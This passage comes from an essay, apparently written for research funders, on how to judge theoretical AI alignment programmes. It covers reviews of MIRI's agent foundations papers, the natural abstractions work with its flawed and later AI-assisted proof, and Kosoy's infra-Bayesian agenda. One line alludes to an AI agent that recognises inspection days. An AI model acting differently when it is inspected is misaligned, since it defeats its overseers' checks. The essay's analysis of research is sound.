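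The choice of papers was less satisfactory. Open Philanthropy preferred work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute, and it wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped write. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had listed a paper on a game theory problem that he thought external reviewers would like better, but it was not among the five.

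He also saw the third and fourth papers as two halves of one result. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships, such as the fact that a program can't print both 0 and 1, and the other paper gave a way to learn frequencies, such as how often 7 appears in π. MIRI was interested because the simplest methods for these two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Someone who read only one of the papers could easily have missed this, but one technical adviser noticed it and thought it might lead to something more exciting.

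### What the reviewers concluded

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the reviewed output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

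The paper on proof-checking programs was an exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. A technical adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but added, "I feel really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, so a difficulty with formal proofs seemed unlikely to matter. A funder who asked only whether the paper was impressive would have got a misleadingly favourable answer.

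Specialists gave very different estimates of how hard the fourth paper was. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found several problems in MIRI's proof of the main theorem, but suspected MIRI could fix them. MIRI later published clarifications.

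In another objection, one adviser pointed out that a system could satisfy the definition in *Inductive Coherence* and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself after more computing. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably in the time it actually has, and preferred research such as double Q-learning, which reduces a common training algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares replied that this research was worthwhile but that other people would do it anyway, so MIRI could contribute more by working on neglected questions.

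Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the foundation might fund. It was much less sure about the agenda's potential than about the progress. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation suggested that he might understand the problem better, but people who find a question promising may also spend longer thinking about it. An outsider could not easily tell which explanation was right.

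The foundation decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Many of its reasons for making the smaller grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when few others were working on it, might bring more researchers into the field, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. The foundation also thought its own assessment might be wrong. In Laudan's terms, it judged the work worth pursuing to some extent without accepting the case for it.

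### When researchers predict their own bad reviews

Before the review, MIRI warned that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed unless they had much longer discussions with its staff. It said this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares also estimated the probability that an external reviewer would call each paper "good".

| Work | External reviewers | Predicted chance of "good" | Reaction |
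|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking programs | 1 | 10% | Impressed |
| Kosoy's draft | 2 | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 8% | Unimpressed |

If MIRI was right about the reviewers, their unfavourable opinions were weak evidence. Suppose that 80% of reviewers are unimpressed by a programme that has made real progress, and 95% by one that has not. One unimpressed review multiplies the odds of real progress by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so an outsider who started at 50% should drop only to 46%. In a field where good work leaves only 30% of experts unimpressed, and the 95% figure is unchanged, the outsider should drop to 24%.

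But a group that had made no progress would have had just as much reason to say that reviewers could not recognise it, so the warning was no evidence that the 80% figure was right. Soares's specific predictions are more informative because people could check them. His figures imply between one and two "good" verdicts from the seven external readings in the table, which is about what happened. He also expected someone to complain that the fourth paper ignored standard simplifications, and a reviewer did ask why MIRI had not used a well-known method of combining forecasts. Soares answered that the paper contained an example in which that method fails.

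He predicted the general tone of the reviews much better than their content. He gave the proof-checking paper only a 10% chance, but it was the one that most clearly impressed its reviewer. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found gaps in the fourth paper's main proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also commented before the review, arguing that the ideas people eventually use to make AI safe will probably have simple cores, so a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem will think, "Oh I could have thought of that". In his view, a proof that looks difficult is a sign that the researchers are still confused. Good ideas often do look obvious afterwards, but if MIRI's staff could discount a reviewer's opinion whether or not the reviewer was impressed, the review could not have changed their minds. An officer who hears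 this argument should ask what evidence would change the researchers' minds.

The best answer to MIRI's warning was Dewey's observation that the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which they could hardly have done without understanding them. The programme officer could test referees' understanding directly by asking each one to summarise the applicants' argument before judging it, and letting the applicants correct the summary. In MIRI's case the results would have been mixed, since Soares broadly accepted one adviser's account of why MIRI studied self-referential proofs but said that another's did not quite capture the reasoning.

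### Dewey's estimate and the 2017 renewal

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller account of his own views. The best case he could make for MIRI's approach was that people may be unable to intervene once AI systems become powerful enough, that developers who lack a satisfying theory of how such systems should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but doubted that MIRI's theories would apply to the first very capable systems.

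His main reason was the lack of a precedent. Theorists already had AIXI, a complete mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, but he had found no case of anyone using such a description to fix a real AI system or design a better one. He also thought that a promising theory would have won more support from AI researchers. He did not treat the lack of support as decisive, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

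He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that they did little other alignment research. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little left to contribute, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

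Dewey's 10% was the chance that the theory would help if it reached maturity. If a £3 million grant had a one in ten chance of bringing it to maturity, the overall chance of success would be 1%. In the officer's example, where success would be worth £100 million, a grant of that size needs a 3% chance to break even. Dewey supported continuing the work at about its existing scale, partly because few other funders would pay for it, but was ambivalent about expanding it.

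Soares replied that the summary was decent but that Dewey had the wrong kind of mistake in mind. Soares was worried about early design choices that seem small but are very hard to undo, such as the choice in the C programming language to mark the end of a piece of text instead of recording its length, which dates from the early 1970s and still causes security flaws. He did not think every bug would be disastrous or that developers needed to prove their code safe. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used, and he gave Shannon's and Turing's work as better examples of useful theory. Those are good precedents, but people chose them knowing how they turned out, and Kelvin's supporters could have found equally encouraging ones for the vortex atom.

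Later that year the foundation increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy attributes the decision largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety who was regarded in the field as outstanding. The foundation had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had made several other large grants in the field.

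MIRI's warning makes this review more significant. On the earlier figures, 20% of reviewers are impressed when progress is real and 5% when there is none, so one impressed reviewer multiplies the odds of real progress by 4 and raises an outsider's confidence from 50% to 80%. But the outsider must also count the reviewers who were not impressed. If ten equally qualified people judge the work independently and only one likes it, the odds are multiplied by 4 × 0.84⁹, or about 0.85, which lowers the outsider's confidence from 50% to 46%.

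The foundation had reasons not to count in this way. It considered this reviewer unusually well qualified, and most of the earlier reviewers had judged different papers. MIRI (2016) had already argued that two of those papers "led directly" to logical induction and were therefore steps in the right direction. The later review supports that argument and suggests that the first reviewers underestimated what the work could lead to. It still gives a funder much better evidence of the quality of the mathematics than of its usefulness for safety.

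### Four arguments for the work

Dewey found it hard to get a clear statement of why MIRI's research was necessary, even after many conversations. One reason may be that its supporters were making several different arguments. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish four:

1. Incidental utility: the research clarifies some questions that matter for AI safety, whether or not it is the best research to do.
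2. Deconfusion: people are too confused about agency to make advanced AI safe, and have to become less confused first, even if they never arrive at an exact theory.
3. Precise specification: an exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one advanced AI system that they understand from the ground up.
4. Prediction: an exact theory would let people predict roughly what any advanced AI system will do, including one that someone else trained by methods nobody fully understands.

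The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend but gives a funder no reason to prefer this research to anything else. The other three arguments imply that nobody can align very capable AI without this research. Rice and Manheim found that supporters sometimes used more than one argument or did not make clear which they meant.

The officer should find out which argument her applicants are making, because each needs different evidence. Applicants who promise prediction should be able to make claims about existing AI models that experimenters can check. Those who promise precise specification need to explain why developers would build AI their way instead of training a neural network. Deconfusion is the hardest to assess, but she could ask for an example of a mistake that researchers stopped making because of the theory.

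### What happened next

MIRI became harder to evaluate after the renewal. In 2018 it announced that it would keep much of its new research private by default. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant of about $7.7 million. That December, MIRI reported that a separate line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI said it would prioritise policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

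None of this shows that the theory was wrong. MIRI's explanation was that too little time remained, and a sound programme can be too slow. But it does mean that the 2016 reviewers were right to ask how soon the work would be useful. Open Philanthropy's advisers had strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years. By "transformative" the foundation meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

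Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are products of deep learning. People can still argue whether they are transformative, but they are far more capable than most researchers expected in 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues began their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, an example of a statement that mathematicians had good evidence for but had not proved. The proof that Lean's users certified in November 2026 came from Alpöge's work with Claude, a deep-learning system.

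This doesn't refute MIRI's argument, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned that developers might build powerful AI before anyone had the theory to make it safe. The fairer test is whether anyone has used the theory to make a deep-learning system safer, and there is no well-known example. By that test, the advisers' judgement looks right so far. They were not neutral, since Amodei worked at OpenAI and Olah at Google Brain, and both later helped found Anthropic. But they knew more than most people about where deep learning was going.

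Soares had identified two points on which he and the advisers probably disagreed. He thought that aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than the advisers expected. That question is still open. He also thought that basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first. The advisers were closer to the truth on this point, because developers kept scaling up neural networks.

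Dewey's preferred alternative came closer to what developers did. They train models on human writing and on people's judgements of the models' answers. But they also reward models for correct answers, whatever reasoning produced them, which gives much less assurance than the step-by-step approval he had in mind.

Small groups and independent researchers, including former members of MIRI's team, still work on agent foundations. Altair, who argues that the field does not need experiments, leads a group called Dovetail. Since MIRI changed course, AI systems have begun to prove major theorems, which could make up for some of the lost time. But MIRI's researchers were mostly looking for the right definitions, and a system that can prove a theorem about an agent may not be able to tell whether the definition of an agent is good.

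## Natural abstractions: an outside review and a proof that failed

MIRI's researchers wanted to define what an agent is. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks theorists also need to know what an agent's goals are about. People care about things like apples and music, not directly about the positions of atoms, so a theory of values needs an account of the larger things that minds recognise.

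Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including human brains and AI systems, will pick out roughly the same things. A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the movement of any one atom makes no difference a metre away. Only a few facts matter at that distance, such as the gear's speed and temperature, so any system that has to predict what the gear will do should end up tracking them.

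If the hypothesis is true, alignment may be easier than many people fear, because developers might be able to find an AI's own concept of, say, human welfare and direct the AI towards it. If it is false, the AI may use concepts that nobody can understand, and developers would first have to get it to use human ones.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell express the idea mathematically as a "natural latent". A latent is a quantity that people infer instead of observing directly. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves. The die's bias is a natural latent, at least approximately, because it meets two conditions:

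- Mediation: the bias explains everything the two halves have in common. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half by looking at the first.
- Redundancy: each half reveals the bias. Someone who has studied one half learns little more about the bias from the other.

The result of the first roll meets neither condition, since it explains nothing about the second half and cannot be determined from it.

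Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use natural latents to ask when people could translate an AI's concepts into their own. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may have different concepts. Suppose the first agent's concept explains everything that two observations share, so the observations are independent once that concept is known. Suppose also that either observation alone determines the second agent's concept. If the second concept could still vary once the first was known, the two independent observations would sometimes imply different values for it. That is impossible because each observation determines its actual value, so the first concept must determine the second. If both agents' concepts are natural latents, each determines the other.

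This argument is short enough for a patient outsider to check. It does not show that the concepts inside a trained neural network meet the two conditions, or that an AI and a person would make the same predictions.

### The 2023 review

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who were not part of Wentworth's programme, published a long review of it. They discussed the work with him and showed him a draft. Wentworth had developed his ideas in many blog posts that mixed theorems, conjectures and intuitions, so the reviewers began by separating these. They distinguished the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those concepts, since the first could be true even if the second were false. They then divided both into a total of nine smaller claims, so that readers could see which were obvious, which were daring and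 which had any proof.

The reviewers also wrote out full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had sketched about eighteen months earlier, though they left some technical conditions of the second unsettled. The first is the telephone theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. After enough stages, any information about the original message that survives must be passing almost perfectly from one stage to the next. The second theorem is that if a short summary can describe a system, most of that system must have a simple mathematical form. Wentworth had hoped to connect this theorem to his account of concepts, and in 2022 he mentioned a proof of the connection. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the result was false too.

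One of the reviewers' main criticisms was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. The telephone theorem describes what information survives over an infinite distance, but a gear's speed, for example, matters only to people nearby. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had been working on finite cases for months. He later conceded that these had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected".

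The reviewers also thought that several key claims had no theorem to support them. Wentworth had said it was basically proven that distant parts of the world affect each other only through small summaries, but the reviewers pointed out that his theorems did not address the size of the summaries. He replied that he had been "a bit overexcited", and that one assumption behind the claim was arguably not true in general.

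A third criticism was that the definitions depend on how someone chooses to describe a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a room, the position of each reveals something about the position of the other. But a physicist could instead describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and knowing one of those numbers might reveal nothing about the other. Wentworth answered that influences in our universe travel locally, so the natural way to describe a system is one patch of space at a time. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists use such midpoints constantly.

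Finally, there were few experiments. Wentworth had begun the theory to test the hypothesis, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits, and that he had much other evidence that might not be clear to outsiders. He said he was trying to find the right answers quickly and would worry about defending them once he had all the pieces.

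He gave a similar reason for his informal style, arguing that theorists should "only add formality when it's the right formality" and that academics often add definitions that don't match reality in order to complete a proof. The theorist who assumed that an AI agent could not recognise inspection days made this mistake. The reviewers accepted that formalising the wrong problem wastes effort, but they also worried that people could think about important problems for years without producing a result that anyone can use.

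An outsider could have learned a lot from this exchange without following any proofs, because the two sides agreed on so much. Wentworth accepted that his theorems did not yet establish his main claims, and the remaining dispute was largely about how hopeful to be. One of the reviewers later regretted not making that dispute clearer, and described Wentworth's writing about the programme as "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

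Soares published his own review that year, which was also unfavourable. He had found a problem with one of Wentworth's technical claims, but his first few attempts to explain it in general terms failed. He then simplified the claim, and Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, which Soares said was rare. Soares suspected that the other technical claims had similar problems, though he had not analysed them as closely. His opinion carries extra weight because he had spent years defending similar theoretical work.

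### A $500 conjecture

By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were working on finite cases and had two definitions of a natural latent. The die shows why they needed both. Suppose its chance of landing on six could be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who sees a thousand rolls can estimate that chance to within about three percentage points, so they might be confident that it is near 40% but not know whether it is 40.1% or 40.2%. The exact chance is a "stochastic" natural latent, even though it can't be worked out exactly from either half of the rolls. A "deterministic" natural latent is one that can be worked out almost completely from each half alone.

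Deterministic latents give much cleaner guarantees about translation. Rounding the chance to the nearest 10% produces one, but this loses information that the halves share. Both halves contain evidence about whether the chance is 38% or 42%, and both figures round to 40%. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

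Suppose two fair coins are linked so that they land the same way 89% of the time. They share 0.5 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A label that never changes explains none of this shared information, so its total error is 0.5 bits. A label that copies the first coin explains all of it, but someone who sees only the second coin is left with 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the total error is the same. No deterministic label does better, but a stochastic label that matches the coins 95% of the time when they agree, and is chosen at random when they don't, has a total error of about 0.275 bits. The best deterministic label is therefore 0.5/0.275 = 1.82 times as bad. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this ratio never exceeds some fixed number C, whatever the two observations are.

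Four months later Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had proved it themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where "∃" means "there exists". Their deterministic latent had errors at most about nine times those of the stochastic one. Readers congratulated them, and one said that earlier results had seemed like minor foundational work but this was real progress. Another posted a helpful summary and admitted to having read only the recap of the problem. Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents", and within two weeks they had released the paper on translation, written with the theorem in mind.

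### The invalid step

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as a project with Dovetail, Altair's agent foundations group. Because Wentworth and Lorell had already put forward a proof, Harwood and Gillen decided to study it and try to improve the factor of nine. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the proof.

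The failed proof was for a supporting result that Wentworth and Lorell had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They proposed replacing the latent with a fresh guess based on only one of the two observations. Since each observation reveals nearly the same information about the latent, the guess should be nearly as good as the original. To prove this, they first imagined hiding the latent most of the time. That shrinks every error by the same factor, so they only had to consider tiny errors. They then used a standard approximation for comparing two sets of probabilities that are almost the same.

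The approximation works only if the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome is close to 1, and hiding the latent does not ensure this. If an outcome has probability 0.1 in one set and 0.2 in the other, shrinking both a thousandfold gives 0.0001 and 0.0002. The difference is tiny, but one probability is still twice the other. The approximation is off by about 12% however small these probabilities become, and the error is much larger when the ratio is further from 1.

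One reader had commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that he was rather suspicious of it. Gillen and Harwood had worked through the proof carefully without finding the mistake, and felt confident of every step. They became worried when they ran a computer search to see how far the factor of nine could be reduced, and it kept finding counterexamples to the theorem. One of them spent a whole day looking for a rounding error in the code, but when they repeated the calculation with much more precise arithmetic, the ratio was still above ten. Wentworth and Lorell then said that they had seen similar cases and had attributed them to rounding errors.

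Wentworth and Lorell started checking the objection at once and posted their progress under it. They soon accepted it, and Lorell helped strengthen the counterexamples until it was clear that no fixed factor would repair the step. They estimated a better than 80% chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They added corrections to the announcement, the bounty and the post that introduced the paper, *Natural Latents*.

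The repairs went slowly. Lorell used a computer to disprove the most general version of one replacement idea. On 31 October 2025 he proved that the guessing step does work under a different measure of error, but he and Wentworth weren't sure it was the right measure. Harwood and Gillen were trying to prove the original conjecture, and Harwood posted partial results. They hoped to show that one of three simple labels (a constant, or a copy of either observation) is always nearly as good as the best stochastic one. A reader ruled this out with an example in which the observations are two strings of random digits with identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a perfect label, but the three simple ones are all poor.

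Even so, Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. They had found no reliable case with a ratio above about 1.82 in tens of hours of automated searching. In January 2026 they guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

### The AI-assisted proof

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof that C can be 1,771. AI models had helped him produce it over about a month. He had not found a clever way to fix the old argument, and he declined to write out the new one in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company".

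Another reader had already written a Lean statement of the conjecture without using AI. With a few connecting lines, Lorell's code proved that version too, which makes it very unlikely that the AI had proved something easier than the real conjecture. Others lowered C to 698 and then to 96, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations. The true value of C is probably close to 2, and a contributor reported that it can't be below about 1.95.

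The theorem is true but so far very weak. For the two linked coins, a C of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic label with an error of at most 1,771 × 0.275 = 487 bits, but a label that never changes has an error of only 0.5 bits. Even with a C of 96, the guarantee is 26 bits. Such a large constant is informative only when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with the information the observations share. One of the people working on the constant expects that a proof with a C in the hundreds would explain little about why the conjecture is true. Lorell next aims to find a smaller constant and a proof that people can understand.

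### What the correction is worth

Wentworth and Lorell responded to a specific objection much as most mathematicians do, and unlike Mochizuki. If they were applying for the officer's grant, she would have good reason to expect them to report any bad news. The episode also shows that their claims had become precise enough for someone to refute, unlike much of what the reviewers had read in 2023.

The episode is less reassuring about the programme's other proofs. For about two months, neither the authors nor the readers who congratulated them noticed the error. Two people found it because they had a reason to spend 20 hours on the details. ARIA funded Harwood's part in the project, so in this case public money paid for outside scrutiny. The officer could ask which of her applicants' main results have been checked this closely. She could also pay a programmer to search by computer for counterexamples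 to any inequality that the proposal relies on. The programmer would not need to understand the proof, since Harwood and Gillen detected the problem by searching this way before they could see what was wrong with the argument.

Honestly correcting an error does not show that the mathematics fits the AI systems it is meant to describe. The conjecture connected two definitions that Wentworth and Lorell had introduced themselves, so proving it did not solve a problem from outside the programme or show whether trained AI systems have natural latents.

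### Tests of the hypothesis

Other researchers have tested whether different AI systems learn similar concepts, usually without using Wentworth's mathematics. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence mixed. Networks trained separately to recognise images often develop similar internal features, but some features appear in only one network. Chan had also worked on a study in which small networks that learned a type of algebra developed different representations, even when they had the same design and were trained on the same data in the same order.

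Larger models have since provided more evidence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared how language models group captions with how image models group the matching pictures. The better a language model was at its own task, the more its groupings resembled those of the image models. Even for the best pairs, only about 16% of an item's ten closest neighbours were the same in both models, though this is far more than chance would produce. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but significant agreement remained about which items are close neighbours.

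These results support a weak version of the hypothesis. But people wrote the captions and chose the pictures, so the models may agree because they learned from human data rather than because the world favours certain concepts. It is also hard to say what result would count against Wentworth's hypothesis. One reader of the 2023 review complained that whenever he found two systems that didn't share a concept, he could tell himself the hypothesis was only about "most" systems.

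A more direct test would look for natural latents themselves. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the first proof, they suggested searching datasets for three variables, each of which explains what the other two have in common. The officer could ask them to name in advance some concepts that should pass such a test inside a particular AI model and some that should fail.

### The streetlight argument

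Wentworth thinks funders who look for visible results are part of the problem. In December 2024 he compared alignment researchers to the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that people who attack the hardest problems usually have nothing to show for years, while those who move to easier ones publish, win grants and attract students who do the same. The field can therefore fill with easy work even if everyone in it is sincere.

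The conjecture's history partly supports his view. It had an exact statement, a prize and a constant that anyone with a good AI model could try to reduce, and people did. Somebody opened a prediction market on how low the constant would go. One contributor said he had spent a great many AI tokens on the problem although he didn't think it was "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda". The difficulties that the reviewers raised in 2023, such as how to choose the right description of a system, have no comparable number to reduce.

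But Wentworth and Lorell chose this problem because they were stuck on it. They had stated their proof exactly, so they learned within about two months that it was wrong. Wentworth's less formal claims went uncorrected for longer. Nobody wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem for about eighteen months, and the reviewers had to get him to withdraw his claim that he had basically proved the summaries are small. Working on less tractable questions made his mistakes harder to find, and there is no sign that it brought him closer to a test of the hypothesis.

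The officer can take the argument seriously without funding people just because they have no results. She could ask applicants to pick one precise question from their hard problem, offer a prize for the answer, and write down in advance what they would do differently if the answer were no. Wentworth and Lorell could have answered that request well. They planned to drop stochastic latents if the conjecture was true, and when the proof failed they began to reconsider how they measured error.

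## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy has already published the kind of list the officer might ask Wentworth for, with dozens of precise questions drawn from one hard problem. She has more than fifteen years' experience in software engineering and began alignment research around 2015, according to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out a plan to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and use it to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy compares such proofs to those in cryptography, where a provably secure system can still fail because someone uses their birthday as a password. Engineers would still have to check that the real AI satisfied the proof's assumptions.

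The learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised learning agent. Dewey thought AIXI had never helped anyone build a real agent. Kosoy agrees that it has serious defects and organises her research around them. Infra-Bayesianism, the best-developed part of that research, addresses the case where none of an agent's hypotheses is true.

### Learning about a world too big to model

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability and raises the probability of those that predict best. The usual guarantees that it will eventually predict well assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, an assumption learning theorists call realizability.

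Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of how Bayesian learning can fail. A learner assumes that a sequence comes from tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. But the actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After those 15 tosses, 5 of them heads, the learner puts the chance of heads at 6/17, or 35%, just before a run of 16 heads. By the end of that run its estimate has risen to 67%, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. However many tosses it sees, it starts each new run giving the wrong outcome a probability of about two-thirds.

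A programmer could add the doubling pattern to this learner's hypotheses, but nobody can add every pattern in the real world. An exact model of the world would also have to include the agent. Kosoy told AXRP (2021) that an agent trying to model itself perfectly would enter a sort of infinite loop.

One of Gelb's readers doubted that a learner always needs to simulate what it is learning about. Suppose a machine takes networks of points and lines and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both are extremely slow to calculate for big networks, but a learner can find out which one the machine reports by giving it n points that are all joined, since the answer will be either n or 1. Another contributor replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that nobody could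 write down a learnable set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe. This is a good defence of the claim that realizability fails, but it doesn't establish how much of the danger from AI comes from that failure.

### Planning for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The set is convex, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. The agent works out the lowest expected value of each action across the set, and chooses the action for which this value is highest.

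In another of Gelb's examples, there are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and people's bets, picks one question and offers a bet on it that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he will be right, so he expects to make 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But Omega picks a question Bob would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per bet.

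Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assumes nothing about how Omega chooses. Her set of probability distributions includes one in which Omega always picks against her, so the worst-case value of betting is −$0.475. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss if one of his hypotheses described Omega's method, but that hypothesis would have to include Omega's model of him.

Economists and statisticians have worked with sets of probability distributions for decades, under the name "imprecise probability", and control theorists also plan for the worst case. Updating is difficult because an agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon the plan it originally judged best. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by recording the reward each distribution implied they would get if events had gone differently. Kosoy says this rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa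 and David Schmeidler had already described in other mathematical language.

### What a regret bound promises

Regret is the amount by which an agent's earnings fall short of some standard. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the best guarantee that a true hypothesis offers. If v is the highest worst-case reward that any action has under the hypothesis, the agent's regret over T rounds is the largest possible value of

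Tv − (the agent's expected total reward)

in any environment that the hypothesis allows.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case with two slot machines. The first gives one point with a probability between 30% and 70%, the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities may change every round. The second machine has the better guarantee, so the agent always plays it and v = 0.4. Suppose the probabilities are in fact 70% for the first machine and 40% for the second in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent will earn about 400 points when it could have earned about 700. Its regret is 300 by the usual standard, which compares it with the best choice available, but zero by Appel and Kosoy's, because the hypothesis guaranteed only 400 points.

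Appel and Kosoy state their definition of "regret" openly and give a good reason for it, since in some environments no agent can meet the usual standard in a reasonable time. But Romer's complaint about mathiness suggests that an officer should check whether the word has its usual meaning. If she didn't, she could easily think the theorem guarantees more than it does.

The definition is also less pessimistic than it looks, because an agent normally has many hypotheses and more than one can be true. If one true hypothesis is that the first machine gives a point at least 60% of the time, an agent with low regret must discover this and earn nearly 0.6 points a round in the long run.

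A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret whichever of the agent's hypotheses is true. For example, a bound of 10√T after T rounds limits the total shortfall to 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.1 a round. After a million rounds, the average can be at most 0.01. Individual rounds can still go badly, because the bound applies only to the total. Most such theorems assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that has to find out by trial and error which of two doors leads off a cliff can't recover from choosing the wrong one, and Kosoy lists such "traps" as a separate unsolved problem.

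Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on the shortfall of an agent that goes through T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S possible states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is H√(S³AT). If the agent can earn at most one point a step, its shortfall can never exceed HT, so the bound is informative only when T is greater than S³A. With ten actions, that means more than 10,000 episodes for ten states and more than ten billion for a thousand states. Kosoy points out that any sophisticated model of the real world would have vastly more than a thousand states. Appel and Kosoy also say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

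### The route to aligned AI

Kosoy's plan has several further stages, most of them much less developed.

| Step | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs consistently when no hypothesis is exactly true | A rule published in 2020 | Theorem |
| Learn from experience with such beliefs | Regret bounds for simple environments (2024 and 2025) | Theorem |
| Learn and plan quickly in large, structured worlds | Candidate languages for describing such worlds | Open problem |
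| Recognise agents and infer their goals | A tentative definition with a few proven properties | Conjecture |
| Reason without treating one's own viewpoint as special | A framework published in 2021 | Partly theorem, partly conjecture |
| Find the user and pursue the user's goals | An informal design | Hope |
| Build the system and confirm the assumptions | An outline plan | Hope |

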